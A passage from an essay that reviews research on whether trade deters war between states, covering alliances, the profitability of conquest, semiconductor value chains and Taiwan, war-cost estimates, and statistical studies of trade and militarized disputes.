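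Third parties can also punish an aggressor by cutting off trade. Li and Yang measured this threat by how much a potential attacker traded with the target's allies. Between 1870 and 1950, more of this trade was associated with fewer attacks. Between 1951 and 2012, this was true only when one of the target's allies was at the centre of a wide alliance network and had enough economic or military power to get the others to join in.

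Each ally may prefer to keep trading with an attacker and leave the others to punish it. This problem is worse in large alliances, which became more common after 1950. Iraq attacked Maltese tankers in the 1980s even though it traded heavily with Italy, which had a defence pact with Malta. Italy lacked the influence to organise a wider response.

*Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* (Choi 2024) criticizes an earlier study of this kind for claiming to explain war when most of the disputes it covers fell short of war. The same caution applies to Li and Yang, who count threats and shows of force as well as fighting.

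A potential attacker can infer little from a country's total trade about who would defend it. Saudi Arabia, for example, sells oil to many countries but is not expected to go to war for them. Aydin, in *The deterrent effects of economic integration*, examined pairs of rival states after 1945 and found that a target's total trade with third parties had no measurable deterrent effect. Trade with fellow members of regional economic organisations did deter attack, as did heavy trade with the United States.

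Kinne (2014), in *Does third-party trade reduce conflict?*, found that attacks were less likely when third parties depended on trade with both sides. Such a country has a reason to want peace, and its threats of sanctions are credible because sanctions would hurt it too. Trade that only gave the attacker more to lose had no such effect. In Fearon's terms, the third party's threat gives the attacker information it lacked.

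Together, these studies support a weaker claim than Jackson and Nei's. Third parties restrain aggressors when they have a large stake in the target and a leading power or standing organisation coordinates them. Since 1945 the leading power has often been the United States, so American leadership is partly a condition for this mechanism, not simply a rival explanation.

Alliances can also spread a war. Wan (2026), in *Thucydides’ Trap or Alliance Trap?*, argues that alliances pull great powers into conflicts, and that war between the United States and China has become less likely as American alliances have weakened. Jackson and Nei's model cannot show this danger because its attackers know in advance whether they will win, so no country unexpectedly ends up in a long war by defending an ally.

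### When one country is stronger than the rest together

The rule for winning a war also determines when no alliance can help. Suppose an aggressor has a strength of 4, four other countries have a strength of 1 each, and γ is 1.5. If the four defend one another, the aggressor needs a strength of more than 6 to conquer any of them. If it persuades one of them to change sides, the two attackers have a combined strength of 5, and the three remaining defenders can hold off only 4.5. If the target has just one ally willing to fight, the aggressor can win alone.

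Once its strength passes 6, the aggressor can conquer any of the others even if all four fight together. If defenders had no advantage, it would need just over half of the world's military strength, which a country producing over half of the world's output might well have. A weaker aggressor could still reach that threshold by conquering its neighbours one by one and using their resources.

Past that point, the only restraint left in the model is the aggressor's own interest in trade. The aggressor would spare any country whose trade was worth more to it than the spoils of conquest, and attack the others.

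Peace between very unequal countries is weak evidence that the weaker one is secure. In *Trade and War*, Tzavellas and Wei (2024) replaced Jackson and Nei's all-or-nothing links with a measure of how far war would disrupt each country's supplies, directly and through other countries. Using data from 1965 to 2014, they found that a typical increase in the inequality of two countries' dependence on each other cut the odds of conflict between them by 22 per cent. In their model, the dominant country can often buy peace with a payment that is small for it but large enough to satisfy the weaker one. A weaker country might also keep the peace by giving way to every demand, which would still count as peace in the conflict data.

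## Why some production cannot be captured by conquest

An aggressor that no alliance can stop still has to decide whether a country is worth more as a conquest or as a trading partner. The spoils of conquest depend on what the country produces and how much of that production would continue under the conqueror, though Jackson and Nei's model takes these spoils as given.

When Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990, the oil was still in the ground, but the occupiers searched the computers in Kuwait City and found that the banks' money had already been transferred out electronically (Brooks, *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, 1999).

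Oil, ore and farmland stay in place after a conquest, and the conqueror can work them with its own engineers or hire foreign ones. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) gives as examples the oil, gas, farmland and neon that Russia has targeted in Ukraine and the Indonesian oilfields that Japan seized in the Second World War. It contrasts these with goods made in a global value chain, where companies in several countries each carry out one stage of production, so an invader that takes one of those countries captures only one stage.

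### When occupying an industrial country has paid

Conquerors can plunder factories even though factories are harder to run than oil wells. In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) examined the German occupations of both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He found that resistance, such as strikes, sabotage and slow work, depended on the occupier, and that ruthless occupiers could suppress it and make the defeated society work for them. He was arguing against a common view that modern nationalism produces enough resistance to make every occupation unprofitable. Where conquest paid badly, as in Belgium in the First World War and at first in the Ruhr, he blamed a lack of ruthlessness.

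Liberman also thought that modernisation helps the occupier, because a rich country has more to take. He argued that people who no longer farm must work for whoever controls the food supply, and that the technology used to spread subversive ideas is just as useful for surveillance.

Occupied France is the clearest example of a conqueror extracting wealth from a modern economy. Germany charged it 400 million francs a day in "occupation costs", more than the German authorities could spend, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*. The charge fell to 300 million in 1941 and rose to 500 million by 1943. Germany also took 92 per cent of France's oil and conscripted 649,000 civilians to work in German factories. These conscripts and the prisoners of war Germany put to work made up about a tenth of the French labour force. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in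 World War II* ranks the payments among the largest recorded international transfers, and estimates that they were equivalent to cutting French consumption by 16 per cent for twenty years. White, in *The Long Shadow of Vichy*, attributes the steady flow of payments to the collaboration of the French elite and the passivity of most of the population. The plunder helped Germany pay for four more years of war, whereas Angell had expected an invader that plundered a modern economy to ruin its own banks.

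Brooks objects that Liberman's cases are not a fair sample. They include only countries that an invader had beaten thoroughly enough to start extracting resources, and a population that fights hard before defeat is likely to resist afterwards too. Germany might have extracted much less from a conquered Britain than it did from France.

Brooks also finds the one case after 1945, the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe, unconvincing. The Soviet Union took a good deal from East Germany after the war, but by one estimate its empire cost it up to 3 per cent of national output in 1980, with nearly two thirds of that going to Eastern Europe. In 1988 a report to the Soviet premier put the subsidy to the East European allies at $17 billion a year. Liberman answers that those allies spent more than the subsidy on their own armies, which added to Soviet power. Brooks doubts that the Polish, Czechoslovak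 or Hungarian armies would have fought for Moscow.

Liberman's calculations also leave out the cost of winning the war and the reactions of other countries, which were often the largest costs. Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you*, a critical review, points out that Japan's expansion brought it into conflict with the far stronger United States, and that Soviet rule in Eastern Europe led to the creation of NATO. Liberman accepts that conquest usually doesn't pay once these costs are included. But if occupation itself is profitable, as he finds, only the fighting and the reactions of other countries restrain an aggressor, and a state strong enough to disregard both has no economic reason to hold back.

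### Why the returns may have fallen

Brooks accepts that ruthlessness can produce obedience, but he argues that the most advanced economies have changed so much since 1945 that an obedient population would no longer yield much profit.

Conquest can no longer capture some production, mainly because companies have spread it across borders. An invader could once have captured nearly everything needed to build a car along with the car factory. Now the engine may come from one country, the body panels from a second and the suspension from a third, and the invader may capture a factory that makes only transmissions. It can build the missing plants, convert existing ones or buy the other parts, but each option costs money it would not have had to spend before.

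The conqueror could also sell the transmissions. The foreign carmaker that uses them might keep buying for a while, but it would soon look for another supplier, because an air raid, a confiscation or sanctions could stop deliveries at any time. If the carmaker owned the factory, it would stop investing there, and the factory would become outdated.

In many advanced industries, the valuable asset is what people know. Some of the best-qualified people will escape, and machines shipped to the conqueror's country are of little use without the workers trained to run them. An overseer can count the sacks a labourer carries, but cannot easily tell whether an engineer who looks idle is shirking or solving a problem. Close supervision also tends to reduce innovation, as does a shortage of money for risky projects. Investors will hold back because the invader cannot credibly promise not to confiscate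 the results, which is Fearon's commitment problem arising within the conquered country.

Companies also increasingly develop technology jointly with foreign firms. By one count, new agreements in information technology and biotechnology rose from 6.5 a year in the early 1970s to 271 a year in the mid-1980s. An invader might therefore capture only part of a technology, or bomb a laboratory its own companies rely on. Brooks adds that a rich state can often buy what it would once have had to conquer. By 1989, a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations were subsidiaries of American ones.

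Brooks reached these conclusions mostly by deduction, and he concedes that too few advanced countries have been conquered to test them. Several of the losses he describes also take years to build up. Lower investment and slower innovation would have mattered little to Germany in 1942, when it needed coal, labour and munitions immediately. Nor can every state buy what it might otherwise conquer. Brooks named the United States, Britain, Germany and France as the states most able to conquer an advanced economy. He did not include China, and foreign governments now restrict what China can buy in the industry it most wants to master.

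### A test on international crises

Pham and Scholten extend the argument about dispersed production. They think trade deters war mainly at chokepoints, where an essential good must pass through one firm or country and has no ready substitute. In their view, a country that exports $10 billion of ordinary steel is much more exposed to attack than one that exports $1 billion of irreplaceable optics. The most important inputs come from earlier stages of production in other countries, beyond the invader's reach.

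They tested this in *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), the academic article behind their essay, by comparing international crises that escalated with those that did not. Their method, qualitative comparative analysis, identifies which combinations of circumstances go with an outcome. Researchers often use it when they have too few cases for ordinary statistics. They decide whether each circumstance was present in each crisis, and then group the crises that share the same combination. With 20 invented crises and two circumstances, the result might look like this:

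| Neighbours? | Heavy value-chain trade? | Crises | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 8 | 7 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 | 1 |
| No | No | 6 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 0 |

Seven of the eight crises between neighbours without value-chain trade escalated, a consistency of 88 per cent. Those seven were among nine escalations in total, so the combination has a coverage of 78 per cent. A researcher would conclude that the combination usually leads to escalation, though neither being neighbours nor lacking such trade is enough alone. Estimating an average effect for each circumstance could easily hide that pattern.

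The method does not estimate how much a given increase in trade lowers the risk of war, and its results depend heavily on where the researcher draws the line for "heavy" trade. It also cannot rule out a common cause, since countries deep in the same value chains are often also rich and allied with one another. Researchers can include wealth and alliances as circumstances, but each one doubles the number of possible combinations. Six circumstances give 64 combinations, many of which may match no historical crisis.

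A sample of crises also leaves out the quarrels that trade kept from becoming crises, so it may understate the effect. Pham and Scholten conclude that value chains reduce conflict overall. Their result is stronger evidence that crises fit this pattern than that value chains caused it. To show causation, they rely on a case study of advanced chips.

### Who makes an advanced chip

No country can make the most advanced chips alone. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them from its customers' designs. A February 2026 Bloomberg Economics report, reprinted in Insurance Journal (2026), puts TSMC's share of revenue from such contract manufacturing at 70 per cent. The table adds details from Pham and Scholten and, for the last stage, from ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025).

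| Stage | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| Raw materials | China and Ukraine |
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (United States), Siemens (Germany) |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom (United States) |
| Machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker |
| Light sources and optics for those machines | TRUMPF and Zeiss (Germany) |
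| Speciality chemicals, including light-sensitive coatings | Japan |
| Manufacture of the most advanced logic chips, which process data | Taiwan, with 62 per cent of capacity |
| Packaging and testing | China and Taiwan; the United States has under 3 per cent |

Pham and Scholten think Taiwan is protected by TSMC's dependence on ASML, Zeiss and other foreign suppliers, which makes its plants a poor prize. If TSMC could make its chips entirely from Taiwanese inputs, China would have a strong motive to invade, because it could seize the plants and move straight to the front of the industry. They call this dependence on suppliers a "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers locked their shields together. Many commentators instead say that Taiwan has a "silicon shield", meaning that the world needs its factories too much to let anyone attack them.

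### What China would hold after an invasion

Mark Liu, when he was TSMC's chairman, said that "nobody can control TSMC by force". If China occupied Taiwan and found TSMC's plants intact, it would hold the buildings, the machines, the stored chemicals and any engineers who had not escaped. It could force the engineers to work, as the ruthless occupiers Liberman describes did. But it could not force a Japanese company to ship more chemicals, or ASML to send spare parts and technicians, because both companies would be outside its power. Nvidia and Apple would be unlikely to send their next designs. TSMC and ASML can also reportedly disable the most advanced machines remotely.

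An invader might well fail to capture Taiwan's chip plants intact. Many military targets in Taiwan are close to economic ones, and Bloomberg's analysts think that damage to the plants may be unavoidable even with precise weapons. Cyberattacks could cut off the plants' power and water. Even after a blockade in which nobody fired on the plants, restarting exports could take months if the production lines had stood idle.

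China would still gain something from seizing Taiwan. Taiwan has about 31 per cent of the world's capacity for less advanced chips, and China has about 32 per cent. The older production lines don't need extreme ultraviolet machines, so China would have a better chance of keeping them running. If it did, it would control most of the supply of the ordinary chips used in cars and household appliances. Captured engineers could also teach Chinese companies much that would help them in later years, even if the most advanced lines stopped running.

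The argument also weakens as the conqueror takes more countries. EconPol's *Complexities and Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* counts only nine countries that consistently rank among the top three suppliers of chips, materials or equipment. A conqueror that took one of them would still depend on the other eight, but one that took all nine would hold the whole chain. Its remaining problem would be getting new ideas from closely watched people with little reason to offer them, as Brooks describes.

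### What a war over Taiwan would cost

Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year. The table gives its estimates of the first-year change in national output.

| | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| World | −9.6% | −5.3% |
| Taiwan | −40% | −12.5% |
| China | −11% | −8.9% |
| United States | −6.6% | −3.2% |

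In the war scenario, South Korea would lose 23 per cent, Japan 14.7 per cent and the European Union 10.9 per cent. Bloomberg's economists based Taiwan's 40 per cent loss on losses in other modern wars instead of modelling it.

They made these assumptions about the war:

- It lasts a year, although they think a few months is plausible. Nobody uses nuclear weapons, and neither the United States nor China strikes the other's homeland.
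- Trade between the United States and China stops completely, and America's allies put 50 per cent tariffs on Chinese goods.
- The world loses Taiwan's chips, and China stops exporting its own. Output falls by 75 per cent in advanced electronics outside China and by 65 per cent in other industries that use chips. Chinese manufacturers are short of 30 per cent of the chips they need.
- Fighting disrupts ports in East and Southeast Asia, and financial markets suffer a shock like the one after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

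The estimated losses depend mostly on an assumption about chips. Bloomberg's economists treat chips as a "golden screw", a small part without which production stops, so they assume that a factory with a third of its usual chips makes a third of its usual goods. Chips account for 15.5 points of South Korea's projected 23 per cent loss, and other trade for only 6, according to The Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*.

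This explains much of the contrast with Mayer and colleagues, who attributed little of America's loss from a war with China to lost trade. In their model, buyers can replace one foreign good with another. Over a decade they probably could, but in the first year of a war it is more realistic to assume that a single missing part can stop production. Stockpiles would reduce the loss. If every industry that depends on chips stopped entirely, the loss to the world would exceed 15 per cent.

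The economists left out a ban on Chinese exports of critical minerals and the possible collapse of the boom in AI shares, either of which would raise America's loss. Their estimates have also changed since February. By June, Bloomberg Economics put the world's loss at more than 8 per cent and Germany's at about 14 per cent, roughly twice the American or Chinese loss, according to *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, 2026). That implies a loss of about 7 per cent for China, four points less than in the earlier report. An older, confidential forecast by the Semiconductor Industry Association put the American loss at 11 per cent if Taiwan's chips were cut off, Taiwan News reported. The association represents American chipmakers, which stood to gain subsidies from a high estimate.

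Some of China's losses would be unrelated to chips. A third of its imports, including oil, coal and metal ores, passed through the Taiwan Strait in 2024, according to IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026). Chinese companies also use the strait to ship goods from southern to northern China. Moving those goods by land can cost three times as much.

Germany's exposure could weaken the testudo. German and Dutch companies control several of its chokepoints, and it would hold only if their governments kept blocking supplies to the captured plants. If China offered to sell Europe Taiwanese chips in return for spare parts, a German government facing a 14 per cent slump would have a strong reason to agree. Leonard describes an exercise in which European officials were confident they could cope if Taiwan's chip exports were halved. The delegates representing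 Taiwan and the United States then told them that the United States would get all the remaining chips.

### Attacking for other reasons

Beijing wants Taiwan mainly for political and military reasons, not economic ones. Every Chinese leader since Mao Zedong has made unification a central goal, and the Communist Party has tied its legitimacy to achieving it. Taiwan also sits in the middle of the island chain from Japan to the Philippines, which American strategists see as a check on China's navy. Bloomberg's analysts think China might attack despite the risks if it believed Taiwan was about to declare independence. China can take land and sovereignty by force even if the war destroys every chip plant on the island.

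The argument that conquest cannot capture production therefore removes one motive for invading Taiwan, and not the strongest. The remaining deterrent is the loss that war would bring. Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, believes this loss restrains Beijing. He says the airport, railways and industrial parks being built in Fujian, the province facing Taiwan, would make little sense if the government planned to fight soon. Leonard also sees no sign of an imminent invasion, though an analyst at Bloomberg Economics told her that deterrence "may be at its weakest point in years".

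China could also try to force Taiwan's surrender with a blockade, which might leave the plants undamaged but would not secure the foreign inputs. Bloomberg's analysts note that Washington might extend its export controls to Taiwan even after a peaceful unification, if China controlled the island's chip industry. Pham and Scholten think value chains could deter a blockade too, but only if other governments made clear in advance how they would respond. Bloomberg's analysts rate a full blockade as even less likely than war, because it could start a war without winning the island.

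A government that wanted to deny chips to its rival would consider a disabled plant a success. Pham and Scholten cite figures that put the US share of the world's high-end AI computing power at 74 per cent and China's at 15 per cent, and the loss of Taiwan would slow the growth of computing power in both countries. In Bloomberg's war scenario, Chinese industry also loses a much smaller share of its chips than industry elsewhere. But China's economy as a whole still loses more than America's in the February estimates, so denial would be expensive and would appeal mainly to leaders who believed they were losing an AI race that they had to win.

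### Building a supply at home first

Before a war begins, countries can also reduce what they would lose in it. The United States has allocated over $50 billion, mostly to bring chip manufacturing home, and TSMC is spending $250 billion on ten plants there. ITIF expects the country to make nearly 30 per cent of the most advanced chips by 2032 if companies make all the investments they have announced.

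Pham and Scholten warn that copying the whole chip supply chain inside the United States can weaken peace. If Americans no longer needed Taiwan's plants, their government would be less willing to defend them. This argument resembles the fragmentation paradox of Mayer and colleagues. Pham and Scholten don't object to a TSMC plant in Arizona, because the rest of the chain would still be spread among allies.

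Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, has the opposite worry, that TSMC's investment could give the United States a larger stake in Taiwan and draw it into a war that he thinks chip plants could never justify. Which effect is stronger depends on how well the American plants could run without Taiwan. For now, the United States has so little packaging and testing capacity that many chips made there may still have to go to Asia before anyone can use them. Pham and Scholten also give too little weight to the fact that moving production away from Taiwan leaves less there to seize.

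China's efforts to replace foreign suppliers, which American export controls have encouraged, would weaken the restraint on war more. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China will not have a working extreme ultraviolet machine of its own before 2030. Once it has such machines, and the chemicals and software to go with them, it would lose less by fighting, and it would gain more by winning because it could run the captured plants without ASML.

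## What the statistical studies of trade and war find

Some of the mechanisms described so far make war less likely and others make it more likely, so theory alone cannot determine trade's overall effect. Since the 1980s, political scientists and economists have tried to measure that effect by counting how often countries that trade heavily fight each other.

### How the studies are built

Most of these studies, like the one by Martin and colleagues, have one observation for each pair of countries in each year. The researcher records whether the two countries had a militarized dispute, which often includes threats of force, and how much they traded relative to their output. A regression then estimates how the chance of a dispute changes with trade among pairs that are alike in distance, alliances, form of government and any other factors the researcher has measured.

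In *Causes of Peace*, Oneal and Russett (2001) applied this design to nearly 10,000 pairs of states between 1885 and 1992. They divided the trade between two countries by each country's output and used the lower of the two ratios. If the trade is worth 20 and the two economies produce 1,000 and 200, the ratios are 2 and 10 per cent, and the pair scores 2. They chose the lower ratio because either side can start a fight, and the side that depends less on the trade is freer to do so.

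Oneal and Russett included up to seven years of past disputes and trade for each pair of countries, to allow for old enemies that trade little. Following a test devised by the economist Clive Granger, they counted trade as a possible cause of disputes only if past disputes and past trade together predicted disputes better than past disputes alone.

To show the size of the effects, the researchers took a hypothetical pair of neighbouring minor powers with no alliance, no recent disputes and low values on the other variables. This pair had a 0.86 per cent chance each year of starting a fatal dispute, in which at least one soldier dies. The researchers then raised one variable at a time from the 10th to the 90th percentile among neighbouring pairs.

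| What increases | Change in the chance of a fatal dispute |
|---|---|
| Trade relative to output | −32% |
| Shared membership of international organisations | −43% |
| Imbalance of military power | −71% |
| Democracy in the less democratic country | −86% |
| Trade, shared membership and democracy together | −95% |

Raising trade to the 90th percentile cut a pair of countries' yearly chance of a fatal dispute to 0.58 per cent, which lengthens the average wait for one from about 116 years to about 172. It cut the chance of a dispute of any kind by 20 per cent. Trade at the 90th percentile was worth only 1.25 per cent of the less dependent country's output, so the estimate comes mostly from pairs in which at least one country had little to lose if trade stopped.

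Oneal and Russett also tested the political scientist Dale Copeland's idea that trade restrains a government only while it expects the trade to continue. A pair of countries whose trade had fallen for seven years had a 0.55 per cent chance of a fatal dispute, slightly below the 0.58 per cent for a pair with steady trade. This is a weak test because the pair with falling trade had traded more in every earlier year, and because a government can foresee an embargo while its trade is still booming.

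### Why some studies find that trade raises the risk

Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, found nearly the opposite for 1870 to 1938. Her sample had 14,341 observations, with 270 disputes and 14 wars. Low to moderate dependence was associated with fewer disputes, but extensive dependence was associated with more, whether or not the two sides depended on each other equally. She found no effect of trade on whether countries went to war, though with only 14 wars she could easily have missed a fairly large effect.

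Some of the disagreement comes from the definition of dependence. Gartzke and Li (2003), in *Measure for Measure*, compared Barbieri's measure, a partner's share of a country's total trade, with the ratio of trade to output. A country's openness, which is its total trade divided by its output, connects the two:

trade share = (trade with the partner ÷ output) ÷ openness

A country that trades little can still have a high trade share, meaning the percentage of its total trade that is with one partner. Suppose two countries each produce 1,000. The first has total trade of 60, including 30 with a neighbour, so the neighbour's trade share is 50 per cent, but that trade is worth only 3 per cent of output. The second has total trade of 600, including 60 with a neighbour, so the share is 10 per cent and the trade is worth 6 per cent of output. Measured by trade share, the first country is far more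 dependent on its neighbour, although the second would lose twice as much if that trade stopped.

Gartzke and Li found that disputes became more likely as trade share rose and less likely as trade rose relative to output. Open economies also had fewer disputes. Barbieri's result may therefore partly reflect closed economies getting into more disputes, rather than trade being dangerous.

The ratio of trade to output is closer to what a country would lose, but it does not capture dependence on goods that have no substitute. Demir (2023), in *How Economic Interdependence Shapes International Security*, notes that most studies use aggregate trade and overlook the parts and materials that go into other products. South Korea bought nearly 90 per cent of its photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical for making chips, from Japan. When Japan began to require export licences in 2019, South Korean chipmakers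 had no other supplier.

Results also depend on which pairs of countries a study includes. Distant pairs such as Bolivia and Botswana count as examples of peace without trade, and thousands of them can hide a benefit among countries that might really fight. Oneal and Russett think such pairs hid the benefit of shared membership in international organisations in a study by Bennett and Stam, which included every possible pair. Shared membership had no significant effect in any of the study's twelve tests, but the evidence for a benefit is much stronger among "politically relevant" pairs, which are neighbours or include a great power. Trade was significantly linked to peace in nine of the twelve tests.

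Distance causes a similar problem, because neighbours both trade more and fight more. These invented figures show how that can mislead:

| | Observations | Disputes | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours, heavy trade | 8,000 | 80 | 1.00% |
| Neighbours, light trade | 2,000 | 30 | 1.50% |
| Distant pairs, heavy trade | 2,000 | 2 | 0.10% |
| Distant pairs, light trade | 8,000 | 12 | 0.15% |

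Pairs of countries that trade heavily have a third fewer disputes than pairs that trade lightly, whether they are neighbours or far apart. But a researcher who ignored distance would find 82 disputes in the 10,000 observations with heavy trade and 42 in the 10,000 with light trade, and would conclude that trade roughly doubles the risk.

Economists predict trade with a gravity model, in which trade grows with the size of both economies and shrinks with the distance between them. *Trade Dependence or Size Dependence* (Hegre 2009) notes that the same model predicts disputes well. When the paper controlled for the size of both countries, the link between trade and peace became stronger, but it now meant that disputes were rarer between countries that traded more than their size and distance would predict. On this reading, the large volume of trade between the United States and China is not in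 itself a sign of restraint, since two economies of that size would trade a great deal anyway.

### Capital markets and development

Erik Gartzke accepts that economic ties promote peace but thinks most researchers have studied the wrong ones. *The Capitalist Peace* (Gartzke 2007) attributes the decline in disputes and wars to economic development, free markets and similar foreign-policy interests. In his account, open capital markets and development matter more than the volume of trade, and together with shared interests they also explain the peace usually credited to democracy. In *Economic Freedom and Peace* (2005), he concluded that spreading capitalism would do more for peace than spreading democracy to poor countries, where he thought democracy did not promote peace.

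Capital markets could help with the problem of private information that Fearon described. When a government threatens war, investors sell its bonds and move their money abroad. A bluffing government would want to stop the losses, so one that keeps threatening while the money leaves shows its rival that it is serious. The two sides can then settle without fighting to find out who is more determined.

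If signals of this kind were the whole explanation, economic ties would stop disputes from becoming deadly but would not prevent threats. Oneal and Russett found that trade reduced fatal disputes more than others, as the signalling argument implies, but that it also reduced minor disputes. They concluded that governments with close ties must convey much of this information through ordinary diplomacy, without threatening force.

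Rich countries with open capital markets also tend to trade heavily, so it is hard to tell which of these keeps the peace. The distinction matters for policy because, if Gartzke is right, two rich countries could stop buying each other's goods without becoming much more likely to fight, as long as their capital markets stayed open.

### Does trade prevent war, or war prevent trade?

Oneal and Russett also measured the reverse effect, that of disputes on trade. Trade between two countries was 33 per cent lower in the year after a fatal dispute began and 26 per cent lower the following year. For disputes of all kinds, the figures were 19 and 3 per cent. *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade* (Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui 2026) found that armed conflict and hostility over trade both reduce trade substantially, while routine diplomatic friction has no effect.

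Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny argued in *Trade Still Follows the Flag* (2004) that this reverse effect accounts for the whole relationship. They estimated two equations together, one in which trade helps explain disputes and another in which disputes help explain trade. They found that disputes reduced trade, but trade did not reduce disputes.

Separating the two effects in this way requires an instrument for trade, as in the work of Martin and colleagues. Distance strongly affects trade, but it also affects whether two countries can reach each other to fight. A researcher who uses distance as the instrument and leaves it out of the equation for disputes will wrongly attribute to trade some disputes that happen because countries are close.

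Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010) made this objection in *Trade Does Promote Peace*, after re-analysing the data from two studies that had found no benefit from trade. One study had left distance out of its explanation of disputes, and the other had not controlled adequately for the countries' size. After correcting both problems, they again found that trade reduced conflict and conflict reduced trade, even when they allowed for merchants who foresee a war and withdraw before it starts.

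The reply is convincing on distance and size, which plainly belong in both equations. Hegre and colleagues also argue on logical grounds that if war damages trade, trade must make war less likely, because otherwise leaders would be acting irrationally. This argument is weaker, because a leader who bears little of the loss can rationally ignore it, and the loss may be smaller than the argument assumes. *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* (Grinberg 2021) found that at the start of the First World War, Britain restricted only a fifth of the goods it eventually kept from its enemies, and a year later it still allowed trade in about half of them.

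### Newer attempts to isolate the effect of trade

A better test would use trade that changed for reasons unconnected with politics. *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the growth of air freight, with data from 1962 to 2014. Cheaper flights increased trade most between countries with a short air route and a long sea route, and the difference between those distances does not depend on how well the governments get along. A ship from Lithuania to Iraq, for example, travels 14,000 kilometres while an aircraft flies less than 3,000, according to two economists writing for CSIS, one of them a co-author of the study. Aviation changed little for Germany and Norway, which already had a short sea route between them.

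By this method, doubling the trade between two countries cut their chance of a militarized conflict by about 30 per cent. Feng and colleagues found a similar result using the Soviet Union's opening of its airspace in 1985, which suddenly shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia.

This is the strongest evidence so far that trade itself reduces conflict, but aircraft also carry tourists, students and business travellers, so some of the effect may come from contact between people. The estimate also may not hold for oil, ore or grain, because air freight suits light, valuable goods such as electronics.

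Feng and colleagues also found that trade made governments less likely to regard each other as rivals. *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (2025) casts doubt on that. It uses a similar method, based on the changing costs of air and sea transport, and finds no detectable effect of trade on how closely two governments align politically. The two studies measure different things, and both could be right if trade makes fighting more expensive without making governments friendlier, though the restraint would then last only as long as the trade did.

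Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, a discussion paper from the Japanese research institute RIETI, uses data from 1976 to 2014. He compares each pair of countries only with itself over time, as Martin and colleagues did in some of their tests, and also removes the effect of anything that affected all of one country's relations in a given year, such as a revolution or a recession. He can then test whether, for example, France had fewer disputes with Spain in years when the two traded unusually heavily.

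Trade still reduced disputes, but only slightly. For two democracies, Ito's estimate implies that doubling trade lowers the yearly chance of a dispute by about 0.03 percentage points, against an average of 0.44 per cent for all pairs of countries. That is a reduction of roughly 8 per cent, far below the 30 per cent that Feng and colleagues found. Ito's method discards all lasting differences between pairs, so errors in the trade records affect the estimate more, which usually shrinks it.

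The effect was about a quarter as large when one country was a democracy and the other authoritarian, and there was no measurable effect between two authoritarian states. Ito's explanation is that voters can punish a government for fighting an important customer. But democracies are also richer on average and have more open markets, so his result could equally reflect the conditions Gartzke emphasises.

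Ito's main estimate compares disputes with trade in the same year, but a dispute may already have reduced that year's trade. He therefore also tested the previous year's trade, which was still associated with fewer disputes overall. This association was no longer statistically significant when he excluded runs of three or more years of conflict and counted only disputes in which a country used force.

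His paper also weakens the case made by Martin and colleagues. Ito ran their code and found that the variable for tariff preferences, which should be 0, 1 or 2, sometimes had values such as 5 or 8. After he corrected it, neither that instrument nor the one based on remoteness gave usable results, and he abandoned both. Those instruments had supplied the 2008 paper's best evidence that trade with a rival prevents war. Ito also failed to reproduce the result of that paper's simpler comparison, which used trade from four years earlier, though his data cover different years.

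Researchers disagree even more about trade with third countries. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Lee and Pyun report that openness to global trade reduces conflict between two countries, the opposite of what Martin and colleagues found for the same period, 1950 to 2000. Lee and Pyun's sample has 243,225 observations, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Free Trade and Peace* (2019). They suggest that a country in a dispute may lose trade with other countries, which prefer a peaceful partner. But Martin and colleagues found that countries in disputes kept nearly all of their other trade. The effect Lee and Pyun found was also weaker between neighbours, who do most of the fighting, than between distant countries. Ito's method cannot settle the disagreement because it controls for everything that affects all of a country's relations in a given year, including its overall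 openness.

### Fighting near maritime chokepoints

World trade might also affect where wars happen. Lenin thought it makes strategic places more valuable and so more worth fighting over. Gallea and Rohner (2021), in *Globalization Mitigates the Risk of Conflict Caused by Strategic Territory*, tested this by dividing the world into 64,818 squares, each 55 kilometres across, and recording whether there was fighting in each square in each year from 1989 to 2018. Unlike the studies of country pairs, this one can include civil wars.

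They then measured how far each square lay from the nearest chokepoint, a strait, cape or canal where shipping lanes narrow. When world trade was low, a location 1,100 kilometres closer to a chokepoint had a higher risk of conflict, and the difference was 25 per cent of the average risk. When world trade was booming, locations closer to a chokepoint had a lower risk. On *The Map*, a Globalization & Conflict web page that accompanies the study, they suggest that major powers have a stronger interest in keeping the routes secure when more trade passes through them.

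Although the sample has 1.9 million observations, world trade has a single value each year, so the comparison between high and low trade is based on only 30 values. Anything else that changed in the same years, such as the aftermath of the Cold War, could produce the same pattern. The proposed mechanism also requires that the powers able to protect a route are not fighting over it themselves. The Iran war of 2026 spread to the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil, and the resulting rise in energy prices hurt economies far from the Middle East (World Economic Forum, 2026).

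### What the data can say about takeover

Most recorded disputes do not resemble attempts at conquest. Ito's data list the most serious action one side took in each of 1,178 disputes between 1976 and 2014.

| Most serious action | Disputes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| War | 90 | 8% |
| Use of force short of war | 518 | 44% |
| Display of force | 297 | 25% |
| Threat of force | 26 | 2% |
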